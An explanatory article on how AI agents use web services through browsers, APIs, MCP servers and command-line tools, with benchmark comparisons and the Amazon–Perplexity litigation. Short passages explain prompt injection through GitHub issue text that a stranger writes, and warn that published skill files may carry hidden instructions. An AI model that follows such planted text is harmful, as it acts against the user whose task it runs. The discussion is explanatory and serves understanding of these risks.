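# How AI Agents Reach Web Services: Command-Line Tools, MCP Servers and the Permissions They Need

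## What does an agent need before it can use a web service?

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task is complete. Much of the work people give agents involves web services such as code hosts, mail, calendars, databases and shops. A language model can't reach these services on its own because it only takes in text (and often images) and produces more text, so the software around it has to provide the access.

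An agent might be given a small job on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their source code. Each project there has a repository, where people report bugs by writing issues and propose changes to the code by opening pull requests, which the project's maintainers can accept or turn down. The agent has to read one issue, change a file to fix the problem, and open a pull request with the change. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on much the same job, which had six steps: find the issue, create a branch (a separate line of work within the repository), apply a prepared change to a file, commit it, open the pull request, and count the files in a directory.

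### The agent loop

Developers call the program around the model its scaffolding. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The loop runs like this:

1. The scaffolding sends the model a request containing the user's task and a list of tools, meaning operations that the model may ask for.
2. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments.
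3. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffolding runs the operation and collects the result.
4. The scaffolding sends a new request with everything from the earlier one, plus the tool call and its result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes one such session with a coding agent. The user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures, and then the contents of two files. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. Its fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

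According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". A program always handles the tool call and can refuse to carry it out. If it refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries something else.

The whole conversation history also goes back to the model on every turn, because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* tells developers to send the full conversation each time.

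Providers count and bill all this text in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. The task, the tool descriptions, every file the agent has read and every result must fit inside it. Anthropic's current Claude models all have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, costs $4 per million input tokens.

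Resending the history makes the cost of a job grow faster than the number of requests. Suppose a job opens with S tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each turn adds d tokens of history. Over n requests the scaffolding sends n × S + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. With S at 10,000, d at 2,000 and n at 20, that comes to 580,000 tokens, or about $2.32 at the Opus price. The last and longest request holds only 48,000 tokens, less than a twentieth of the window. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means recognising the unchanged beginning of a request and charging less for it. When a session approaches the limit of the window, Anthropic's scaffolding replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

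### Tool schemas

The model learns what it may call from a tool schema, which gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A schema for reading a GitHub issue could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_issue",
  "description": "Read one issue: its title, text and state.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "owner": {"type": "string"},
      "repo": {"type": "string"},
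      "issue_number": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["owner", "repo", "issue_number"]
  }
}
```

To read issue 1347 in a repository called Hello-World, whose owner has the user name octocat, the model would output this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "get_issue",
  "input": {"owner": "octocat", "repo": "Hello-World", "issue_number": 1347}
}
```

The scaffolding looks up the code for that name, runs it with these arguments and returns the output. If the code fails, the scaffolding returns the error message, marked as an error, so that the model can correct the call or abandon it. The model receives the schema and the result but never the code. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes the model's arguments conform to the schema. This prevents the model from leaving out the issue number, but it can still give the wrong one.

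Schemas are text, so a large catalogue of them takes up many tokens. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured the descriptions of 120 tools for one of Alibaba Cloud's networking services. The descriptions took up more than 56,000 tokens even on models that encode them compactly, and more than 166,000 on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. As a rough guide, OpenAI suggests that developers start a turn with fewer than twenty tools, because models choose more accurately from a short list. Some scaffoldings now load schemas only when the model searches for them.

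### What an API is

The code behind `get_issue` still has to fetch the issue from GitHub. It does so through GitHub's API, or application programming interface: the documented requests through which one program uses another. On the web these requests mostly travel over HTTP, the same protocol by which browsers fetch pages. Here is the request for the issue, in the form that GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* prescribes, without the address of the server:

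```
GET /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347
X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10
Authorization: Bearer YOUR-ACCESS-TOKEN
```

GET means that the program wants to read something; creating a pull request would take POST instead. The rest of the first line identifies the repository and the issue. The second line names the version of the API for which the developer wrote the program, and the third carries the access token, of which more below. GitHub answers with a status code, 200 for success, and a block of structured data. Cut down from several dozen fields to five, it reads:

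```json
{
  "number": 1347,
  "title": "Found a bug",
  "state": "open",
  "body": "I'm having a problem with this.",
  "comments": 0
}
```

A program can get the issue's title by reading the field called `title`, regardless of where or how GitHub's web page displays it. GitHub also reports failures explicitly, using status codes. It returns 301 if someone has moved the issue to another repository. If someone has deleted the issue, it returns 410, or 404 when the user has no right to read the repository.

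An agent needs four things before it can use a service. It needs a way to find out which operations exist, whether from a schema, a manual or the model's training. It also needs a way to invoke those operations, results in a form the model can read reliably, and a credential that the service accepts.

A credential is data that a program presents to show that it may make a request. For web services it is usually an access token, a long string of characters that lets its holder make certain requests for a limited time. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, such as permission to read repositories. Anyone can read the issues of a public GitHub repository without a credential, but reading those of a private one requires an access token with read permission for issues, and editing an issue requires write permission. The user can create the token by hand or grant one through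 OAuth, a standard that lets a person allow one application to act in another without sharing a password. Anyone who holds an access token can use it, and GitHub's *Getting started with the REST API* advises developers to guard tokens as they would passwords.

Readable results can expose the agent to prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The `body` field above contains whatever the author of the issue typed, and on a public repository that author may be a stranger. The scaffolding copies that text into the same context window as the user's instructions.

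### From hand-written adapters to a shared protocol

At first, developers met all four needs by hand, one application at a time. Alier Forment and colleagues recount that OpenAI brought tool calls into wide use in 2023 under the name "function calling". Before that, developers generally had to extract the model's intended action from free text. Function calling gave the request a set format, but developers still had to write every schema and all the code behind it. A GitHub connection built for one application was also of little use in the next, because each had its own conventions.

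If M applications each need to reach N services, and every pair needs its own adapter, developers have to write M × N adapters. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of M + N implementations. For 10 applications and 50 services, that means 60 implementations instead of 500 adapters.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* said that every new data source required its own custom implementation, and proposed an open standard instead. A service publishes its tools through an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can connect to that server. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it with ready-made servers for GitHub, Slack, Google Drive and a few other systems.

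Competitors adopted MCP quickly. By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers, four times the figure at the start of the year. Download counts overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but that probably doesn't fully explain a fourfold rise in seven months.

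The M + N argument has limits. Someone has to write each server, and most services do not have one. Li and colleagues compare the roughly 10,000 MCP servers with a 2024 count of more than 1.2 million public API specifications. The gap is more than a hundredfold, though not every specification belongs to a service that anyone would want an agent to use. The protocol also defines only how applications and tools exchange messages, not what a tool called `search` should do, so two servers may implement it differently. The saving also depends on both sides using the same version, and MCP went through four versions in its first thirteen months, some of them incompatible in practice. A fifth followed in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol project plans a release every six months, with the next due in March 2027.

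On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that looks after Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined as top-tier members. The new foundation's board decides on budgets, new members and new projects, but Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) says the project's existing maintainers keep control of technical direction. In the short run, the donation changed who holds the trademarks more than who writes the specification. Soria Parra remains one of the protocol's release managers.

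### Three routes to the same service

An agent can use GitHub through its website. The scaffolding gives the model control of a browser, and the model reads the page's text or screenshots and clicks and types where a person would.

An agent can run a command-line tool, a program operated by typing text commands, such as GitHub's `gh`. The scaffolding then needs to provide little more than a shell, the program that accepts typed commands, because the model has usually learned how `gh` and similar tools work from its training text.

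An agent can also call an MCP server. The server publishes a catalogue of tools with their schemas. The scaffolding's MCP client fetches the catalogue and forwards the model's tool calls to the server.

The agent opens the pull request differently on each route. In the browser, it finds the right form, fills it in and clicks a button. On the command line, it runs `gh pr create` with a title and a description. With GitHub's MCP server attached, it calls the `create_pull_request` tool with the same title and description as arguments.

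## Why not let the agent use the website as a person does?

A website already offers people nearly everything a service can do, and nobody has to build an adapter for it. An agent that can operate a browser, which developers call a browser agent or web agent, can therefore try any service with a website, including the many that publish no API.

### How a browser agent works

The scaffolding starts a browser and gives the model tools for operating it. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave their web agents 21 tools for actions such as clicking, typing, switching tabs, taking screenshots and running JavaScript.

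The model can receive the page as a screenshot, in which case it has to work out from the picture where to click. It can also receive the page's structure as text. Browsers build an accessibility tree for the screen readers that blind people use, and this tree lists the headings, text fields and buttons on the page with their labels. Cut down to four lines, GitHub's form for opening a pull request might reach the model like this:

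```
- heading "Open a pull request"
- textbox "Add a title" [ref=e41]
- textbox "Add a description" [ref=e44]
- button "Create pull request" [ref=e52]
```

To enter the title, the model calls the typing tool with the reference `e41` and the text. The scaffolding types the text into the browser and returns the result, often with a fresh copy of the tree. The model then fills in `e44`, clicks `e52`, and reads the next page to check that GitHub opened the pull request. It had already opened the repository, found the right tab and chosen which branches to compare. Most of these steps take a full turn of the agent loop. On the command line, `gh pr create` does all of this in one command.

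### Why it is costly and fragile

Real pages are much longer than four lines. The tree includes every menu, link and footer, and each copy stays in the conversation history that the scaffolding sends back on the next turn. When Bechard and colleagues had agents create records on a business platform, the web agents used an average of 513,000 tokens per task, while agents that sent the same data to the platform's API used 42,000.

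Long chains of actions also give an agent more chances to fail. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, a chain of 40 actions succeeds about two times in three (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, but each repair adds turns. Setting a filter on a list takes a few requests through the API, but some agents in the same study spent 30 to 50 browser calls on it and often ran out of turns before they finished.

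A redesign can move or rename a button that an agent needs. Older automation scripts broke when this happened. A language model can usually find the button again, but it has to read more of the page and makes more wrong clicks.

Some pages are hard for an agent to operate even when nobody has changed them. Many business applications embed one page inside another in a frame, or iframe, which has its own structure. Bechard and colleagues describe a web agent that had to order an iPad Pro from a company's internal catalogue. It reached the right page but got lost in the frame, and it never completed the order despite a long and expensive series of attempts. An agent using the API also made mistakes, garbling the data in one request and sending others to addresses that did not exist. But each error returned a message it could act on, and it placed the order at about a tenth of the cost.

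Pages also show data without labelling it for programs. A person can read a monthly total off a bar chart, but the page may contain only the drawn bar, while an API would return the total as a number in a named field.

### What "stable" means for an API

Developers call an API stable when a program written for it today should keep working. The provider numbers or dates its versions so that a program can keep requesting the one it was written for, as the GitHub request in the previous section did with `2026-03-10`. The provider also documents each operation, announces in advance when it will remove one, and reports failures explicitly. A company makes no such commitments about its web pages, and can rearrange them overnight or show two customers different layouts to see which one sells more.

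APIs fall short of this standard too. ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run IT support and other internal services, has an impersonation feature that lets administrators temporarily act as another user. Bechard and colleagues' agents found what looked like the right API address for it and received the success code 200, but the impersonation never took effect. ERPNext, an open-source system for accounts, stock and orders, has a field called `so_required` whose value means the opposite of what the name suggests. An agent that trusts the name saves a wrong record and gets no error message.

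### The ServiceNow comparison

Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow ran the most direct comparison of agents using a browser with agents using an API. They wrote or adapted 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab (a code host similar to GitHub) and 207 on ERPNext. Typical tasks were creating a record, filtering a list or updating an order. The researchers reset each platform to the same starting state before every task. Afterwards, a program checked the state of the platform, or the agent's answer if the task was to find information.

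Three types of agent attempted every task using the same model. Web agents used the browser. Terminal agents had a command line and a file system, and wrote their own requests to the platform's API. MCP agents could call only the tools of a ready-made, open-source MCP server for the platform. The table gives overall success rates and the average model cost per task.

| Model | Web agent | Terminal agent | MCP agent |
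|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

The web and terminal agents were about equally successful with three of the four models, and the differences were smaller than the standard error of around 1.5 points for the whole set. Only Gemini did clearly better in the terminal. In these results, the browser's disadvantage is therefore mainly its cost. Web agents cost two to eight times as much as terminal agents and accounted for $6,115 of the roughly $8,650 spent on one pass through all the tasks.

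ServiceNow sells one of the three platforms, but the terminal agents were also cheaper than the web agents on the other two. The choice of tasks did not favour the API either, because the researchers adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from WorkArena and WebArena, two test sets that other researchers had built for web agents.

All four models date from early 2026, and Anthropic alone has since moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, so success rates will have risen. It is less clear whether the gap between the interfaces has changed. Bechard and colleagues repeated the comparison with two much smaller models that anyone can download and run. With Gemma-4-31B, the terminal agent succeeded on 46.1% of tasks and the web agent on 25.0%. With Qwen-3.6-27B, the figures were 54.5% and 34.8%. Web agents lost the most with weaker models, so they may also gain the most as models improve, although models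 that take fewer wrong turns will still have to read the pages.

No agent in the study was reliable enough to leave alone with routine work. Each ServiceNow task type came in ten variants, with different records and values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed all ten variants for 40.6% of the task types and the web agent for 48.4%. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent did so for 45.5% and the web agent for 15.2%.

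### Where the browser did better

On GitLab, web agents succeeded more often than terminal agents with every model. The margin ranged from 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, which is well within the noise, to 10.1 points with GPT-5.4. Most of the difference came from two kinds of task. The first was starring a project or following a user, which takes one click on the page, while the API requires the agent to look up an identifier first. The second was reporting figures such as a ranking of contributors by number of commits. GitLab displays that ranking, so the web agent could read it from the page, while the terminal agent had to compute it from the project's history.

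The gap between web and terminal agents was widest on ServiceNow's impersonation tasks. Web agents completed 95% of them, with two clicks, and terminal agents completed none. Impersonation depends on cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request, and no terminal agent worked out how to capture and resend them. ServiceNow also has a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows that its public API does not cover. Terminal agents would have failed more often if the test set had included tasks that required this editor.

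Browser access gave no clear advantage in reading dashboard charts, though the task might seem to suit it. Web agents completed 36.2% of these tasks and terminal agents 39.1%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

Terminal agents beat web agents most clearly on tasks that required assembling a result from several parts. They completed 89.0% of the form-filling tasks on ServiceNow, against 67.0% for web agents. On ERPNext tasks that linked several records, they led 71.0% to 57.0%.

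Because the two types of agent failed on different tasks, an agent with both interfaces should in principle beat either one, but only if its model chooses well between them. With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, at least one of the two types solved 89.1% of the tasks. Bechard and colleagues built a hybrid, which scored 72.1% with Sonnet, slightly below both single-interface agents. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for data. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid scored 83.0% at $2.57 a task, the best ServiceNow score of any agent in the study.

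*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result. According to Bechard and colleagues, agents with API access outperformed browsing-only agents on WebArena, and agents with both did best. The later study also found APIs valuable, but its results for agents that used both were less encouraging, at least with a mid-range model.

### Why the MCP agents scored so low

An MCP server also gives an agent a programmatic interface, but it can lack the tools a task needs, which mostly explains the results in the right-hand column of the table. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but none of them could order from the catalogue, read a chart, impersonate a user or handle several common types of record. That put 210 of the 330 tasks out of reach, and the MCP agents' success rates on ServiceNow ranged from 11.5% to 18.5%. The ERPNext server offered only seven tools, but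 they could create, read or update any type of document, and the MCP agents scored between 55.6% and 68.9% on ERPNext.

This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because the tasks on the two platforms also differed. Bechard and colleagues therefore recalculated the success rates using only the 444 tasks that all three types of agent had the means to do. With Sonnet 4.6, the MCP agents' success rate rose from 32.9% to 51.6%, still far below the web agents' 69.6% and the terminal agents' 72.7%. Even where a tool existed, it was often too narrow. A tool for creating an incident report might accept a handful of fields when the API behind it accepts dozens, and an agent that needed one of the missing fields could not complete the task.

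A further test replaced the whole catalogue with a single tool, `api_call`, which can send any request to the platform's API. The agent had no command line or files. It matched the terminal agents at a fraction of their cost, succeeding on 73.5% of all 729 tasks at $0.15 each with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% at $0.25 each with Opus 4.6.

So the low scores are only weak evidence about MCP as a protocol, since an MCP server could publish a tool just like `api_call`, but they are some evidence about the servers that people can download today. The test also shows that most of the terminal agents' lead over the MCP agents came from unrestricted access to the API rather than from the command line itself. The command line still has uses that these short tasks barely tested, such as saving a large result to a file and searching it, or changing fifty records with one script.

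Bechard and colleagues conclude that companies that run such platforms should make everything a user can do on the page possible through the API too.

### Pages that publish their own tools

WebMCP is meant to give agents some of the benefits of an API while they stay in the browser. Google (2026) describes it as a proposed web standard that lets a site offer structured tools to agents. The developer either writes the tool as a JavaScript function or adds annotations to an ordinary HTML form. A shop could publish a tool called `add_to_cart` that takes a product number and a quantity. An agent visiting the page would call that tool instead of searching for the button.

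The idea of letting web pages offer tools to agents grew out of a problem with logging in. According to community notes published by the W3C, the main standards body for the web, a developer named Nahas noticed that users are already signed in to the sites open in their browser, and built an extension that let pages offer MCP tools within that session. Microsoft's Edge team presented WebMCP in August 2025 as a joint effort with Google. A public trial began with version 149 of Chrome, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). Microsoft's *WebMCP* page listed its own trial, due to expire on 17 November 2026.

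Google expects WebMCP to make agents more accurate and reliable, which is plausible given how much trouble the web agents had with forms. But if a site publishes only a few narrow tools, the agent has to go back to clicking for everything else, as with the MCP servers in the ServiceNow comparison. The agent also has to open a page to find out which tools it offers, and because the tools run inside a live page, a program without a browser can't use them.

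### Does the agent need the service's permission?

A site operator who publishes tools has at least indicated that they expect agents. The same is true of one who publishes an API, which normally comes with terms of use, request limits, and a procedure for granting access. If an application misbehaves, the service can revoke its access token without locking out the user.

A browser agent often works in a session where the user has already logged in. Its requests can look like the user's own and have all of the user's permissions. The company that runs the service may not know that an agent is making the requests, and may object when it finds out.

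Amazon objected to Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can shop for the user. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

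Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Browsers send each website a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

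According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity was committing computer fraud by hiding when an agent was shopping and by sending sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Congress wrote the law to stop digital "breaking and entering", and that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of it. Perplexity also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so if a customer may browse and buy on Amazon, the software the customer chooses may do so too.

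On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding "strong evidence" of a violation and issuing a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still running. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data its agents had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Chesney relied on an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures. The facts of that case closely resemble those of the Comet dispute. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. About a week after Chesney's order, the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

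On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means people and companies. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before them, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, and did so from the user's own machine. This also distinguished the case from Power Ventures. The judges added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution.

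The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That could shift the legal risk from the company that makes an agent to the customer who runs it. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, also points out that the opinion doesn't specify how much of the work a provider can do itself before a court may decide that the provider, not the user, is accessing the site.

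Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and says that server evidence contradicts what the judges heard. The accusation matters because the August ruling depended on the factual question of who was accessing Amazon's computers.

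### Can a service use its interface to shut out rivals?

Perplexity has argued throughout that Amazon's real concern is competition. An agent that goes straight to the product a customer asked for skips the advertisements and suggestions that earn Amazon money. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which it put into the search bar of its site and app in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). By then it had blocked automated visitors from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Scot Wingo, an e-commerce analyst quoted by Modern Retail (2025), expected the company to fight for a long time to remain the "front door" for shoppers.

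The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among the organisations that filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit also gave some weight to shoppers' interests, writing that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

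Amazon argues that intermediaries normally ask permission. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair, but a delivery app is a business that sits between the restaurant and its customers. Perplexity would liken Comet to a browser, which nobody needs a shop's consent to use.

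Much of the disagreement is about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon has a reasonable case for wanting to know when software is placing orders, if only to deal with mistakes and fraud. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so it depends on the goodwill of a company that may be its competitor. Goldman thinks service operators need the power to keep hostile traffic out, but will claim more of that power than they need. If every site could set legally binding conditions on how people visit it, ordinary users could break the law without knowing it.

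This problem remains with an API, because the provider decides which operations to include and who can use it. Developers who use an API get clear permission, but the provider can refuse or withdraw it.

Amazon has also shown that it can block an agent without a court order. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can shop on other companies' sites. Constantin reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta declined. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details, while Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". On the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, and customers who sent it to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions of use. The August ruling did not prevent this, because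 it limited what Amazon could claim under hacking law but did not oblige Amazon to serve an agent it can recognise.

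## What happens when an agent runs a command-line tool?

An agent with a command line fixes its GitHub issue much as a programmer at a terminal would, mainly by using the shell. According to Alier Forment and colleagues, the model also gets a few operations for reading and editing files, and typically one line of instructions mentioning available programs such as `gh` and `git`, which tracks versions of the code.

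### From command to result

The agent works in a folder that holds a copy of the repository. To read the issue, the model outputs a tool call whose only argument is a line of text:

```json
{
  "name": "shell",
  "input": {"command": "gh issue view 1347 --json title,body"}
}
```

The first words choose the operation and the issue. Anything that begins with two hyphens is a flag, an optional setting, and this one requests two fields of the issue as structured data. The rest happens outside the model:

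1. The scaffolding hands the line to the shell, which finds the program called `gh` and starts it as a process, meaning a running program. The process normally runs under the user's own account on the computer. It also receives a copy of the environment variables, which are named values that one program passes on to the programs it starts.
2. `gh` determines from the folder's settings which repository the user means, and reads the access token that it stored when the user logged in.
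3. `gh` sends a request to GitHub's API with the access token attached, and GitHub returns the data.
4. `gh` prints the result, or an error message, and stops. As it stops it leaves behind an exit code, a number that indicates how the run went.
5. The scaffolding collects the printed text and the exit code and sends them to the model as the result of the tool call.

At a terminal, the command and its output look like this:

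```
$ gh issue view 1347 --json title,body
{"body":"I'm having a problem with this.","title":"Found a bug"}
```

GitHub's *gh issue view* shows that without the `--json` flag, the same command prints the issue's title, author, labels and text in a layout meant for people. A model can read either format.

The model now creates a branch, edits the file with the scaffolding's editing tool, commits the change and uploads it, using `git` for everything except the edit. Then it opens the pull request:

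```
$ git switch -c fix-1347
Switched to a new branch 'fix-1347'

$ git commit -am "Fix the bug from issue 1347"
[fix-1347 3f2a9c1] Fix the bug from issue 1347
 1 file changed, 1 insertion(+), 1 deletion(-)

$ git push -u origin fix-1347
...
$ gh pr create --title "Fix the bug" --body "Fixes #1347"
(address of the new pull request)
```

GitHub's *gh pr create* explains that if a pull request's description contains "Fixes #1347", GitHub will automatically close issue #1347 when a maintainer merges the pull request.

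For `gh`, an exit code of 0 means success, 1 an error, 2 that someone cancelled the command, and 4 that the user has to log in, according to GitHub's *gh-auth* (2026). The code is useful, but the model still has to read the text the command prints. If an agent attaches two screenshots to its pull request and one upload fails, `gh` still creates the pull request and prints its address, but exits with an error code. An agent that looked only at the code would conclude that the pull request hadn't been created and try to open another.

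### How the model knows what to type

The model knows `gh issue view` from the manuals, tutorials and programmers' questions in its training text. The request it receives doesn't describe the command. Alier Forment and colleagues cite Peter Steinberger, the developer of the agent OpenClaw, who argues that models have seen far more of the Unix shell than of tool schemas, which are a recent invention. This is plausible for `git` and `gh`. Two of the seven scaffoldings in Alier Forment and colleagues' study don't support MCP, and agents in those two completed every run using only commands.

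A model's training data can't cover a company's in-house tools or the latest additions to well-known ones. For example, `gh` gained the `--attach` flag for images and videos only in September 2026, so the flag is missing from the training data of most models in use today. Agents usually get around this by running the command with `--help`, which prints its purpose and flags. The model can then use that output to write a better command on the next turn. An incorrect command can also produce the help text. Since version 2.100.0, `gh` prints it in full when a coding agent misuses a command, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). People get a shorter message, presumably because a page of flags after every typo would annoy them.

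The shell also lets the model combine programs. The last step of the GitHub job is to count the files in a directory, which takes one line:

```
$ find docs -type f | wc -l
14
```

The vertical bar is a pipe. It sends the output of the first program, a list of files, to the second, which counts the lines. The model reads only one number, however long the list is. `gh` has a similar filter built in. GitHub's *gh help formatting* describes the `--jq` flag, which takes a short query and prints only the matching data, so an agent can search a long list of issues and read just the titles it needs.

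Such filtering also saves tokens on every later turn. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* names tool descriptions and intermediate results as the two main ways tools use up tokens. A script that changes many records in one run saves turns too, but a mistake in the script affects every record.

`gh` was easy to use this way before anyone had agents in mind. *Scripting with GitHub CLI* (GitHub, 2021) explains that when `gh` sends its output to another program instead of a screen, it separates columns with tabs, drops the colours and stops shortening long titles. Programmers wanted this for their scripts, and it also helps scaffolding that captures a command's output.

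### Skill files

A model may know `gh` thoroughly and still not know that a particular team branches from `develop` and wants the tests run before every commit. Developers put such knowledge in a skill, a folder of instructions and sometimes scripts that teach an agent one kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and the format is now an open specification that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and several other scaffoldings support. The main file, `SKILL.md`, might read:

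```
---
name: open-pull-request
description: How this team proposes code changes.
---
Start the branch from develop, not main.
Run the tests before you commit.
Always pass --title and --body to gh pr create.
```

At the start of a session, the scaffolding shows the model only each skill's name and description. If the task calls for a skill, the model reads the rest of its file. Until then, a hundred skills take up little more of the context window than a hundred short descriptions. The instructions are advice, and a model can overlook them like any other text in its context.

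In April 2026 GitHub added a `gh skill` command that finds, installs and updates skills kept in GitHub repositories (GitHub, 2026, *Manage agent skills with GitHub CLI*). The company publishes a skill for `gh` itself and recommends updating it after each release. The skill gives a model whose training ended a year ago a way to learn about newer flags like `--attach`. GitHub does not verify published skills and warns that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts, a risk with other packages too.

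### What a tool designed for agents adds

In March 2026 Google released `gws`, a command-line tool for Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Docs and the other Workspace services. It is labelled "not an officially supported Google product", and its developers warn of breaking changes before version 1.0. Its author, Justin Poehnelt, who has since left Google, designed it for agents from the start. *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, his essay explaining the design, argues that agents need output a program can parse, a way to look up what a command accepts, and protection against what they make up.

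Most command-line tools have a fixed list of hand-written commands, but `gws` builds almost all of its commands when it runs. For each of its APIs, Google publishes a Discovery Document, a machine-readable description of every operation and its arguments. When the agent types a command beginning `gws drive`, the tool fetches the document for Drive, builds the Drive commands from it, uses them to interpret the rest of the line, and only then logs in and sends the request. According to Google's design notes, `gws` keeps each document for 24 hours. An operation that Google adds to the API should therefore be available within a day, without an update to the tool.

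Here an agent lists two files:

```
$ gws drive files list --params '{"pageSize": 2, "fields": "files(id,name)"}'
{"files": [{"id": "1aB...", "name": "Budget"},
           {"id": "9xY...", "name": "Minutes"}]}
```

The input and all of the output, including error messages, are in JSON, the format the API itself uses. Poehnelt favors JSON input because a flag like `--title` cannot easily express nested data. Creating a spreadsheet whose first sheet has a name, two frozen columns and a hundred rows would take ten flags, or one block of JSON that goes to the API unaltered. The `fields` argument limits what Google sends back. According to Poehnelt, a single Gmail message with all its fields can fill a large part of a context window, and the instructions shipped with `gws` tell agents to set `fields` every time.

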